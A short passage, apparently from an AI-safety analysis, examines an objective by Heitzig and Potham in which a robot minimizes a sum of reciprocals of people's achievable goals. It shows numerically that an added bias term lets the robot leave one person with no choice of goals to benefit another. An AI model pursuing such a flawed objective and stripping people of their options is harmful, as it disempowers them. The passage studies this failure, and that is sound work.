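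Heitzig and Potham's sum of reciprocals, which the robot minimizes, is meant to prevent that trade. Suppose two people can each achieve two goals with certainty, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the robot takes one goal away from one of them, that person's term alone is 1, and no gain for the other person can make up for it. The squaring bias removes this protection. With 2.5 added to each person's sum, the starting total is 1/4.5 + 1/4.5 = 0.444. Leaving one person with one goal and the other with four lowers the total to 1/3.5 + 1/6.5 = 0.440, so the robot would leave one person with no choice of goals to give the other person two more.
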